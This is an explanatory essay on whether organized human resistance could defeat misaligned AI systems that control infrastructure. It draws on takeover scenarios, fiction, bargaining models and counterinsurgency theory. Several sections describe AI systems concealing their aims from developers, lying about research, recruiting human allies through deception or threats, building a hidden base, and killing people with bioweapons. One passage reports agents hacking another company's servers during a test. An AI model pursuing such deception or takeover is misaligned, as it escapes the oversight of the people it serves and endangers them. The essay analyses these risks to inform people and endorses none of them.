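# Could organized human resistance succeed against AI-controlled infrastructure?

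## What resistance to AI control would mean

Resistance to AI control means organized action by people to remove, limit or outlast AI systems that have taken over the infrastructure of a country, or of the whole world, against the will of its inhabitants. These systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. They run the power stations, communications networks, transport and weapons. No such takeover has happened. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that much research deals with preventing a takeover and very little with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

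*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic way of restoring it, perhaps while living in material comfort. Whether resistance could work is therefore largely a question of whether disempowerment would be permanent. The definition that Gruetzemacher takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report leaves this open: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is impossible, resistance fails by definition, but people living through a takeover could not easily tell whether it was impossible or only extremely costly. Gruetzemacher also suggests that precautions taken beforehand, such as power plant shutdown controls that only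 people can operate, might make an otherwise impossible recovery merely costly.

People could also lose control to AI without a fight. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial when an AI system intentionally undermines human control. He calls it accidental when it results from how a society is organized, for example when people have depended on AI so long that they have lost the skills to do without it, or when they cannot agree to switch it off. Resistance has an opponent only if the loss of control is adversarial, and that opponent adapts to whatever people try. Such an opponent is an AI occupier, meaning AI systems that control a society's infrastructure against the will of its people.

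### Shutdowns, protests and sabotage today

Switching off a faulty system today is much easier than resisting an AI occupier. The operator owns the building and can call on engineers, the police and the courts. In the mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of incident, the response is confined to a single data center, the warehouse of computers on which AI systems run. In the most serious, governments shut down power and production over wide areas, and he expects the loss of medical care, food and water to affect billions of people. Even then, the authorities still have working means of control, whereas resistance begins when those means have failed or the occupier has them.

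Data centers today are lawful businesses with human owners, and legislatures, regulators and courts can restrict or close them. What people might do under an AI occupier gives nobody a reason to damage a data center now. Journalists also use "AI resistance" to mean local communities organizing against data centers that use scarce water and pollute the air (Waging Nonviolence, 2026).

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking or physical attack. This sabotage would happen before any takeover, and the threat of it works by deterring governments, which can weigh it and back down.

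### Forms of resistance and meanings of success

Resistance against an AI occupier could take four forms. Insurgency is a prolonged armed campaign by a weaker, irregular force against whoever governs a territory, and the ruler's effort to defeat it is called counterinsurgency. Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment or processes that the opponent relies on. Noncooperation is nonviolently withholding work, obedience, taxes or information. Cyber operations are attempts to enter, disrupt or spy on the opponent's computer systems. The borders between these forms are not sharp. For example, it is noncooperation if an electrician refuses to repair a generator, but sabotage if he repairs it badly on purpose.

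Each form of resistance depends on a different weakness in the opponent. Noncooperation can hurt only a ruler that needs people's cooperation. Cyber operations need flaws that people can find and use before the AI occupier repairs them. Insurgencies have usually fought human enemies, whose soldiers tire and whose public at home is sensitive to casualties. It is unclear what would replace those pressures if the enemy were software.

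Success is harder to define, partly because "control" is a loose word. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control comes in degrees and at different levels, and one always has to ask who has it. People in a valley who grow their own food and pump their own water may control their harvest but have no say over the national grid. Success can therefore mean any of four things.

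- Regaining control: people again decide what the society's infrastructure is for, and can make it do that.
- Denying the AI occupier a resource, such as the electricity of a region, a supply of chips, or the labor of a trade.
- Raising its costs, so that holding a place or pursuing a policy takes more guarding and repair than before.
- Surviving, with enough people and skills outside its reach to try again later.

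Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. It seems that an AI occupier could likewise lose control without people regaining it, if resistance wrecked its ability to achieve its goals but left people no better able to achieve theirs. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system, which means cutting it off from what it runs on, from neutralizing it. If people restored power and networks after only containing the system, they could be back where they started. A blackout that stopped every data center in a country would therefore deny the AI occupier a resource and do people terrible harm, but it would not yet return control to them.

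Making control harder to maintain is worthwhile only if the AI occupier has an alternative it would prefer to accepting the added difficulty, such as leaving a region alone or granting a demand. Human rulers often have such an alternative, but a misaligned AI might not, and people couldn't tell because they wouldn't know its goals.

### Three reference cases

How much resistance could achieve depends most on what the AI occupier still needs from people. Three cases show the range.

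A dependent AI needs human workers for power, repairs and chips. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them what to do with their hands. A repair crew at an electrical substation could work this way without understanding the AI system's plan, but the system could not make the repairs without the crew. Lee thinks such a society would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do. He also doubts that people would put up with living this way, which is the basic case for noncooperation.

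Workers' power to resist would depend largely on how many of them an AI occupier needed and how skilled they had to be. Cotra raised the possibility of a thousand unskilled workers, while Lee thought tens of millions. The AI could watch and feed a thousand people in one compound and replace any who refused to work, but controlling tens of millions would be harder. Skilled workers would also be more difficult to replace. Lee suggests that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that AI companies would already have trained their systems on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that a sufficiently general system would work it out by trial and error. If she is right, specialists would have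 much less leverage in a strike.

A partly automated AI can run existing equipment with robots but still needs people to replace much of it. Machines in a data center might swap out failed parts and tend the generators, while the metal for the next generator comes from a mine in Chile where robots do 99 percent of the work and people must do the rest. The mine is Lee's example, as are the telephone poles that somebody must climb and the crawl spaces through which somebody must pull cable. Such jobs are scattered across the world, so no single district could house everyone needed to do them. If people stopped work, the data center would keep running at first, and the strike would affect the AI occupier only later, as equipment wore out. The outcome would then depend on whether the spare parts or the strikers' food ran out first.

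A general strike would take nothing essential from a self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and reproduce its whole industrial base without people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Robots would mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the buildings and power stations needed to run them. Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when such AI might exist, and Lee allows that it might never exist.

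The assumption that people survive is also safer in some cases than in others. Cotra observes that an AI occupier that wiped out the workers it depended on would destroy itself too. A dependent or partly automated AI therefore has an interest in keeping alive at least as many people as it needs. A self-sufficient AI would not need people, so their survival would depend on its goals or on how hard they were to kill.

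Real situations would fall between the cases. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, many robots are at work, and it is not clear how hard the remaining people would be to replace. Anyone organizing a strike in that period could not reliably predict how much it would achieve, and the AI occupier might not be able to either.

### Capability and dependence

A highly intelligent AI system may still need people to do physical work, such as electricians. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be capable of operating robots that build and repair power plants while people still do that work because nobody has handed it over. She also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while depending on people for key physical tasks.

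In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring the gap by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people were removed. In farming today, it would fall to zero. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can first produce anything at all, parity when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. She applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants, and she expects research to reach each stage first. An AI occupier might therefore have reached supremacy in research and still fall short of adequacy in production. The dependent and the partly automated AI both fall short of adequacy in production.

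The scale also distinguishes levels of self-sufficiency. At bare adequacy, an AI occupier could survive without people, but a general refusal to work would still be catastrophic for its output. It would lose nothing from such a refusal once AI reached supremacy in production. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a wholly automated military, and that a takeover would be trivial.

### Advantages on each side

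The AI side is usually credited with advantages in surveillance, speed, and coordination among copies. One system could watch cameras, messages and payments everywhere at once, and act on what it saw within seconds, where a human committee needs days. It could also remotely switch off or degrade networked machines through their software. Copies of one system might follow a common plan without the quarrels that divide human movements. *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humanity and have more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated.

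The advantages usually listed for humans are numbers, dispersal, physical presence, and bodies that don't need a power grid. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND makes the strongest case for dispersal as an advantage in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tested the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, plentiful and widely spread for AI to wipe out, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible. This supports the view that people would survive, but it has little bearing on whether the survivors could take anything back.

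Several of these advantages are weaker than they look. People have the advantage in numbers only if we count physical bodies, since software can be copied, while robots are physical objects, as Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Surveillance works only where there are sensors, power and network coverage. Copies that share a plan may also share a flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on the same models, and an AI occupier built from one model seems open to the same problem. A person can live without electricity, but a modern city has great difficulty doing so, and Sienicki and Sienicki include people's own dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

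Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, along with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Surveillance and speed help an AI sense and decide. Intervening in the physical world takes robots, weapons or obedient people, and an AI that depends on humans is weakest here. The failures Chin and colleagues list include being overwhelmed by too many small disturbances at once, which is roughly what a large, scattered population could hope to cause. A self-sufficient AI with robots to spare would be far harder to overwhelm.

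### Why the evidence is indirect

No society has lived under an AI occupier, and nobody could ethically create one as an experiment. The nearest events are far smaller, such as an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents found an unplanned way to communicate and hacked into another company's servers for days. Past strikes and insurgencies were against human rulers, who needed food and sleep and could lose heart. Engineers can estimate how long a power plant runs without maintenance, but not how well a future AI system would improvise. Scenario writers can describe an AI occupier, but they have to choose its powers themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about arguments for catastrophe, insist that each step needs its own support, because evidence for one step does not automatically carry over to the whole pathway. Arguments for successful resistance should meet the same standard.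 To conclude that a strike by power workers would bring down an AI occupier, one has to show that it needs those workers, that enough of them would refuse to work while it watched them, that it could not replace them in time, and that people could then take over what had stopped. A wartime strike is good evidence about whether workers would refuse, but it doesn't show whether an AI occupier would need them.

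## Scenarios by novelists and risk analysts

In most films and novels about war with machines, people lose their cities in the first days, fight on for years from the ruins, and win. Analysts who write about AI risk mostly describe a much shorter conflict, or none, because the machines in their scenarios hide their intentions until they are sure of winning. Storytellers have a reason to prefer a long war, since there would be little story to tell if everyone died on the first night. In both kinds of scenario, who wins depends largely on what the writer assumes the machines lack.

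### Four fictional wars

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to round up the survivors in extermination camps. A soldier from 2029 explains how people resisted. They moved at night, and although the patrolling machines had infrared sensors, they were not very intelligent, and people learned how to destroy them. Skynet then built robots that looked human, but rubber skin gave away the early models and dogs could detect the later ones. The resistance finally won by smashing Skynet's defense grid. A labor strike would not have hurt Skynet, which has its own factories and needs almost nothing from people. It loses because its robots are easy to outwit and its defenses depend on a single grid. A system capable of inventing time travel would probably have built better patrols.

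In *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, people darken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines respond by using human bodies as a power source, keeping them in pods with their minds in a simulated city. They don't need people's work or consent, so refusing to cooperate achieves nothing. Their weakness is the simulation, whose rules a few people learn to break. The premise is physically wrong, because a body gives off less energy than its food contained and the machines would do better to burn the food. The strategy in the 2003 sequels is more interesting. The machines have destroyed the free human city five times before and can do so again, but a rogue program threatens them too. The hero offers to fight it in exchange for peace, and they accept.

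Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) begins with an AI called Archos turning cars and household robots against their owners. Cities are the most dangerous places because the machines were designed for streets and stairs. People who reach rough country have time to organize, notably in the Osage Nation in Oklahoma, until Archos develops robots that can follow them. Archos is physically located in Alaska, so a human army can march on it. Some robots gain a will of their own and join the humans.

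*Reign of Steel* (1997), David Pulver's setting for a tabletop role-playing game, comes closest to the situation of people under an AI occupier, because the machines have already won the war. By 2047 more than a dozen AIs have divided the world into zones. They distrust each other and disagree about what to do with the remaining humans. Some exterminate them and others use them as slaves, while the AI in Washington rules through a puppet government and the one in London mostly leaves people alone. People survive where these policies leave room for them, but they have little prospect of winning unless their rulers fall out.

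### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky wrote his 2022 post on Cold Takes partly for readers who find the idea of a war with AI comical. He argues that AI systems could outnumber humanity even without superintelligence (intellect far beyond any human's), if each copy were as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. His reasoning is that training an AI model, the long computation that creates it, takes much more computing power than running it afterwards.

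He supposes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. If the training lasted a year, the same computers could then run some 300 million copies for the next year. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on each. Both inputs are guesses, adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and a tenfold error in either one changes the answer tenfold. Even 30 million tireless researchers with a common purpose would be a formidable opponent, though they couldn't do physical work themselves.

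Karnofsky concedes that if everyone realized the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers running these copies. He answers that the AIs would first secure what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, build military equipment and plan. Human allies won over by money, deception, threats or a promise of better treatment later might rent it for them. Alternatively, the AIs might stay on a company's own servers and pretend to do profitable work. If they already operated many military drones, they might defend a piece of territory themselves or make a deal with a government to defend it for them. Once the base could do enough damage in return, he expects people to hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

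This reverses the usual roles, because the AIs are the insurgents until their base is safe. They hide, recruit, and avoid isolated attacks that would fail. Karnofsky compares them to a population that waits to revolt until it has a real chance of winning. People hold the territory and the weapons during this period, so his argument is mainly about whether they would notice in time. He thinks there would be warning signs, but observes that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly.

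The base would also depend on trade with outsiders. While the AIs are hiding, they can buy chips, electricity and building work from people who don't know who the buyer is. Open war would end most of that trade. The base would then need large stocks, a protector with an industrial economy, or factories that could run without outside help. Karnofsky's post lists ways to acquire such things but doesn't estimate how long they would take.

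### Takeovers with almost no fighting

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose its misalignment. The evidence is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing China. Its later systems win the trust of the US government, and an AI named Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world. For about three months, robots cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels while people go on living among them. Then, in mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone within hours, using biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and its drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

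In this ending, nobody resists because nobody knows there is a threat. By the time people find out, the AI Consensus-1 is already self-sufficient. People had the most leverage earlier, when the first robot factories still needed human builders, but they were helping willingly then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a slower story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, escapes from the company that trained it and secretly gathers money, computers and human helpers. While it still needs people, it releases a disease that causes cancers. The survivors, who need treatments and are short of workers, hand more and more of the economy to AI systems. Sable depends on people for years, but they cannot use a strike against it because they come to depend on it even more. Humanity dies out later, after Sable has developed its own technology. Yudkowsky and Soares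 offer the details as an illustration, since they believe a real superintelligence would find a method that nobody today could foresee.

Another argument is that people would never see a conflict between humanity and AI. They might see a very successful company that lobbies well, or a war between two AI-assisted countries, with humans on every side. An AI could leak its design to a rival state, so that each government felt forced to give its AI more power as protection against the other's. Anyone who saw the pattern would have to convince neighbors who worked with the AI and profited from it. Karnofsky argues more narrowly that even a known AI base could leave the scale of the threat ambiguous. The difficulty is real, since members of a resistance movement need to agree on who the enemy is. But the argument is very hard to refute, because a world with no hidden AI campaign would look much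 the same.

### Chess with missing pieces

The AI safety educator Robert Miles compares a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster, in which the amateur will lose and there is little point in discussing the moves. But strong chess players have long given weaker ones a chance by removing some of their own pieces, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal noted in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* The blogger, whose rating was about 1100, tested this by playing the chess program Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549, after removing some of the program's pieces. With equal pieces, those ratings imply that the blogger would win about one game in 1.3 million.

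titotal won about 90 percent of games against Stockfish when it played without its queen, by avoiding bad blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, the human started with 39 points of material against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, which raised the human's advantage from 30 percent to 50 percent. Stockfish lost about half the games without two bishops and about 2 percent without a rook. In the rook games, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. Stockfish won every game when it was missing only a knight.

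By the usual count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. The results differed because the extra rook sits in a corner until late in the game, and Stockfish had usually won back the advantage by then. Human armies might have the same problem against an AI. Forces that take months to mobilize, or that belong to a government that doesn't yet believe there is a war, are of little use early in the conflict.

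Later programs have weakened the result. Stockfish plays as though its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor approach when it is far behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes a version of another program, Leela, trained to play with pieces missing. It overcomes its handicap more often than not, and playing against it feels like playing while tired. In the comments on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* on LessWrong, a player rated about 2100 online reports losing badly to the version that starts without a queen. The advantage a person needs therefore depends on whether the machine has practiced against people, as an AI occupier presumably would have.

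It is still true that some handicaps are too large for any intelligence to overcome, since nobody can win at chess with only a king. titotal admits that the experiment provides very little evidence about how large the handicap would have to be in a real conflict, where secrets, new technology and betrayal all favor the cleverer side. But the blogger also thinks humans could have an advantage if they caught a rogue AI early, with the world's militaries united against it while it still relied on people for electricity and servers. One reader replied that a superintelligence would not let people discover the fight until it had already won. Chess cannot settle that dispute, because both players can see the board and know that the game has started.

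### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the premises of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's essay with comments, so readers can follow the disagreement point by point. Buterin's main complaint is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though scientists in the same scenario have cured cancer by 2029.

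He starts with the biological attack. Better air quality could reduce transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Constant genetic monitoring of the environment would make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed. He is also hopeful about computer security, because in the long run developers could use the best bug-finding AI on their own software before releasing it. He wants people to have their own AI systems that check what they are told, as a defense against manipulation. He does not claim that people would win cleanly, only that a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to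 lose.

Buterin names three conditions for all this. Local authorities, rather than the leading AI, must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but questions who would do it. In his scenario every leading AI is misaligned, so the attacker would be supplying the defensive equipment and could quietly neglect the projects that would work. He also fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months seems a small lag when new physical infrastructure takes years to spread. He suggested that a company could compare its AI's list of promising defenses with one from human experts, and treat a glaring omission from the AI's list as a warning.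 Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what such an omission meant.

Buterin's measures seem most effective before a takeover. An AI occupier that controlled the ventilation, laboratories and phones could turn them off, so their value to a later resistance would depend on how many worked locally, without network authorization. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be much less tidy than his ending, which he and his colleagues kept simple partly to save words. He can imagine "a messy war", but still expects the AIs to be more skilled and in a stronger position.

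### When fighting is a bad bargain

An AI that still depended on human-run infrastructure would have good reasons to avoid open war. If people united to shut down electric grids and attack data centers, the AI could do terrible damage and still lose. It would do better to make itself useful and use its wealth to attract allies. Any fighting would then resemble counterterrorism, with the AI and its human partners pursuing the minority they had failed to win over. This makes a dramatic war less likely, but it does little for a resistance's chances, since most of the people whose help it needed would be on the AI's side.

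The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from the fact that most conflicts of interest never become wars. He uses the bargaining model from political science, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and war destroys part of it. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each, so both would do better with an equal split. In general, if one side wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful deal always leaves an extra d to share.

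Goldstein nevertheless concludes that war between humans and AI systems of roughly human power is relatively likely, because the conditions for a deal may be missing. One condition is that the two sides roughly agree on who would win. If people gave the AI a 10 percent chance and the AI gave itself 60 percent, people would insist on at least 0.72 of the pot in the example above and the AI on at least 0.48, which add up to more than the whole pot. The sides could disagree like this because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

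Second, each side has to believe that the other will keep its word. An AI with a 30 percent chance of winning this year might accept a quarter of what is at stake, but if its chance rose to 70 percent next year, it could demand more than half. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, and the AI would have a reason to strike before they did. An off switch is especially hard to bargain over, because accepting one would weaken the AI. Wars between people also tend to stop at conventional limits, such as a coastline or the sparing of civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

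Commenters on Kokotajlo's repost extended the question to several misaligned AIs. Lukas Finnveden expects them to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter thought one AI might instead offer people a deal against its rivals. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence. The same objection would apply to the truce at the end of the *Matrix* films.

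Goldstein excludes systems dramatically stronger than humans from the model, comparing them to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses so little by fighting that it has no need to bargain. For an AI occupier, d would consist largely of the work people could withhold and the equipment they could damage. An AI that depended on that work and equipment would have a lot to lose and might make concessions, but a self-sufficient AI would have much less reason to, whatever it had promised beforehand.

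### The assumption behind each story

Changing a single assumption is often enough to reverse the outcome of these stories.

| Story | Assumption on which it turns | What follows if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | Skynet's robots are too dim to find everyone | The survivors die before they can organize |
| *The Matrix* | The machines need human bodies | They have no reason to keep people alive |
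| *Robopocalypse* | The enemy is one mind in one place | Other copies carry on after the final battle |
| *Reign of Steel* | The AIs are disunited | People have no gaps to survive in |
| Cold Takes | The AIs can keep their plans secret until they have a base | People shut down the main server sites first |
| *AI 2027* | Secrecy lasts until the AI has self-sufficiency and a decisive weapon | A longer war begins while the AI still needs people |
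| Yudkowsky and Soares | The AI stays hidden while people grow dependent on it | Workers can refuse while it still needs them |
| No visible conflict | Human disunity lasts | A shared alarm brings governments together |
| titotal | People discover the AI early and unite | Their larger resources come into play too late |
| Buterin | People have capable AI systems that are loyal to them | The attacker supplies the defenses |

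The AI's secrecy matters most in the analysts' scenarios and hardly at all in the novels once the fighting has started. The two groups seem to contradict each other partly because analysts mostly ask whether an AI could gain control, whereas novelists begin their main action after it has revealed itself. A resistance under an AI occupier would face the novelists' situation, but probably without a single target like the bunker in Alaska.

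### Why a scenario has no probability attached

A scenario can refute the claim that something is impossible. For example, a coherent story in which software hires people to act for it is enough to refute the claim that software could never threaten people because it has no body. But the writer chooses what happens at every point, and readers can't tell from the story whether an event had a 90 percent chance of happening or a 9 percent chance.

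In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to extinction into steps. AI activity must first have serious effects in the world, and these must spread. Attempts to intervene must fail, civilization must suffer a catastrophe, and then survival or recovery must fail. They do not calculate a probability of extinction.

If a story has six steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 53 percent chance of happening. At 70 percent per step, the chance falls to about 12 percent. Adding detail therefore makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, even though it makes the story more vivid. But many different stories can lead to the same ending, so the ending may be likely even if each story is improbable. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about safeguards, which can lower the risk along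 one path by blocking an essential step but may leave other routes open. The same caution applies to hopeful stories, since a successful uprising also takes many steps.

Even scenarios meant as predictions have this problem. *AI 2027* states that its goal is accuracy, but a note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, keeps the original dates to change fewer things at once, and says that the speed of AI progress matters more to the story than the year.

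Agreement among scenarios is weak evidence when they share an assumption. *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares both depend on an AI that hides its aims from the people who built it for as long as it needs to. If hiding them turned out to be harder than it is in these stories, both scenarios would fail.

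## Theories of why rulers need the ruled

Many soldiers and political theorists have concluded that even a brutal ruler depends on other people for something, such as information, money, work, or men willing to carry guns. If this is true of any ruler, people under an AI occupier would have something to withhold, but they might have nothing if it is true only of human rulers.

### Fish, water and informers

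In *On Guerrilla Warfare* (1937), which is about resisting the Japanese invasion, the Chinese communist leader Mao Zedong compared the people to water and guerrilla fighters to the fish that live in it. Fighters who mistreated villagers would turn them into enemies and die like fish on land. China was too weak to drive the invaders out quickly but large enough to fight a long war. Mao treated guerrillas as an addition to a regular army and did not expect them to win such a war alone.

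A government fighting guerrillas usually has more soldiers and better weapons, but it doesn't know who the guerrillas are. A fighter who hides his rifle looks like any other villager. The villagers know who he is because they feed him or have seen him come home at dawn. They will talk only if they expect the government to protect them from reprisals, and they are more likely to talk if they think it has a right to rule. Shelling the village makes them doubt both. On this view, known as population-centric counterinsurgency, the government has to protect people and earn legitimacy before it can get the information it needs to find the guerrillas.

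Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (2007) lists the rules that David Galula, a French officer and veteran of the Algerian War, drew from this reasoning. In his view, the population is the objective. Its support comes through an active minority, who will come forward only if they believe the government will win. The government never has enough troops for the whole country, so it must work area by area. The last rule is that people's loyalty depends on which side they expect to win and which side threatens them most.

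In December 2006, with American troops fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps published *Counterinsurgency*, or FM 3-24, the Army's first field manual devoted to the subject in 20 years. It directed soldiers to restore basic services and help set up local government as well as fight. In the U.S. Army's *Army, Marine Corps unveil counterinsurgency field manual*, lead author Conrad Crane described insurgents and governments as two forces "both fighting for legitimacy". A later Army companion manual, quoted in Aftergood's *Tactics in Counterinsurgency* (2009), is blunter, listing fear and violence alongside good government and services among the ways to win or lose people's support.

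In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas separates what civilians prefer from how they act. He doubts that sympathy for one side explains much of their behavior, and argues that they mostly cooperate with whoever controls the place where they live. An armed group wants to punish only those who help its enemy, because people have no reason to cooperate if it kills at random. It relies on neighbors to identify the enemy's helpers. Some neighbors inform to save themselves, and others to settle private quarrels.

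Kalyvas expects most selective violence, meaning violence against people named by informers, in places where one side is dominant but its enemy can still reach in. Informing is more dangerous where the two sides are evenly matched, since the victim's friends can take revenge, and where one side has complete control, there are few enemies left to inform on. An AI occupier could offer food or medicine in return for names, and even people who hated it might accept.

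### Governments that won by force

Several governments have beaten insurgents without doing much to please the population. Hazelton argues in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017) that winning requires three things. The government makes deals with rival elites, such as warlords and traditional rulers, who supply fighters and information in return for money, office or impunity. It controls civilians by brute force, so that food and other resources stop reaching the insurgents. And it attacks the insurgents until they are unable or unwilling to continue.

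Her main case is Malaya, which FM 3-24 had counted among its good examples. From 1946 to 1960 the British colonial government fought a communist force that had 5,000 to 10,000 guerrillas at its height. The guerrillas lived off poor tin miners and rubber tappers who lived in camps at the edge of the jungle, so the British forced the workers into guarded settlements and controlled their food. Violent incidents fell from an average of 507 a month in 1951 to 89 in 1954, and fighters who surrendered that year gave hunger as one of their reasons. In El Salvador, by contrast, the army cleared whole rural areas but failed to cut the insurgents off from the people or to win over rival elites. The government survived but had to settle for a peace agreement.

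Hazelton chose only campaigns in which the government kept power, so her cases can show that reform was unnecessary there, but not how often coercion fails. She also grants that the British were likely to win in Malaya because the guerrillas were few, had no outside support, and were fighting on a peninsula that was easy to isolate.

Hazelton's argument is still discouraging for human resistance. An AI occupier could ration food at least as efficiently as a colonial government, and it could buy the help of governors, managers and militia leaders. But the British in Malaya needed the elites who made deals with them, and thousands of soldiers to guard the settlements. Under her theory, a ruler must still satisfy some people, but far fewer.

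### Sharp's theory of obedience

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action, based his theory of resistance on rulers' dependence on other people. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he writes that rulers are not omnipotent and do not generate their own power. He traces it to six sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as beliefs, material resources, and sanctions (the means of punishment). All six depend on obedience, since a ruler needs people to do things like collect taxes and guard prisons. People obey out of habit, fear, duty, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference or lack of confidence, and if enough of them stop, the ruler's power collapses. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, stresses that in this theory people threaten a ruler by actively refusing to obey, not by grumbling.

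Martin thinks the theory is useful to activists but leaves out much of what keeps people obedient. Factory workers could in principle walk out and start production somewhere else, but the police would evict them from other people's property, and the company could usually replace them easily. Workers are also divided by pay, skill, sex and ethnicity, and many of them benefit from the system that exploits them. McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, criticized the idea of consent from a feminist standpoint, and Martin also doubts that women could end male domination just by withdrawing their consent.

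A more serious objection for people under an AI occupier is that a ruler needs somebody's obedience, but not necessarily his victims'. If he can bring in workers from elsewhere, or wants the land empty, his victims have nothing to withhold. According to Bernstein's *Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler. But she singled out Denmark during the Second World War as a case where nonviolent protest worked against the deportation of Jews. The German occupiers wanted nothing from Denmark's Jews, but they wanted other Danes to cooperate. An AI occupier's victims might have no such protection unless the workers it needed were willing to strike on their behalf.

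Arendt also wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only "robot soldiers" could change that. Roger Berkowitz discusses the passage in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He points out that somebody has to build, program and maintain the robots, but doubts that this would restrain a tyrant much, because electricians can justify their work to themselves more easily than agents who arrest and kill dissenters.

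### Gradual Disempowerment and its critics

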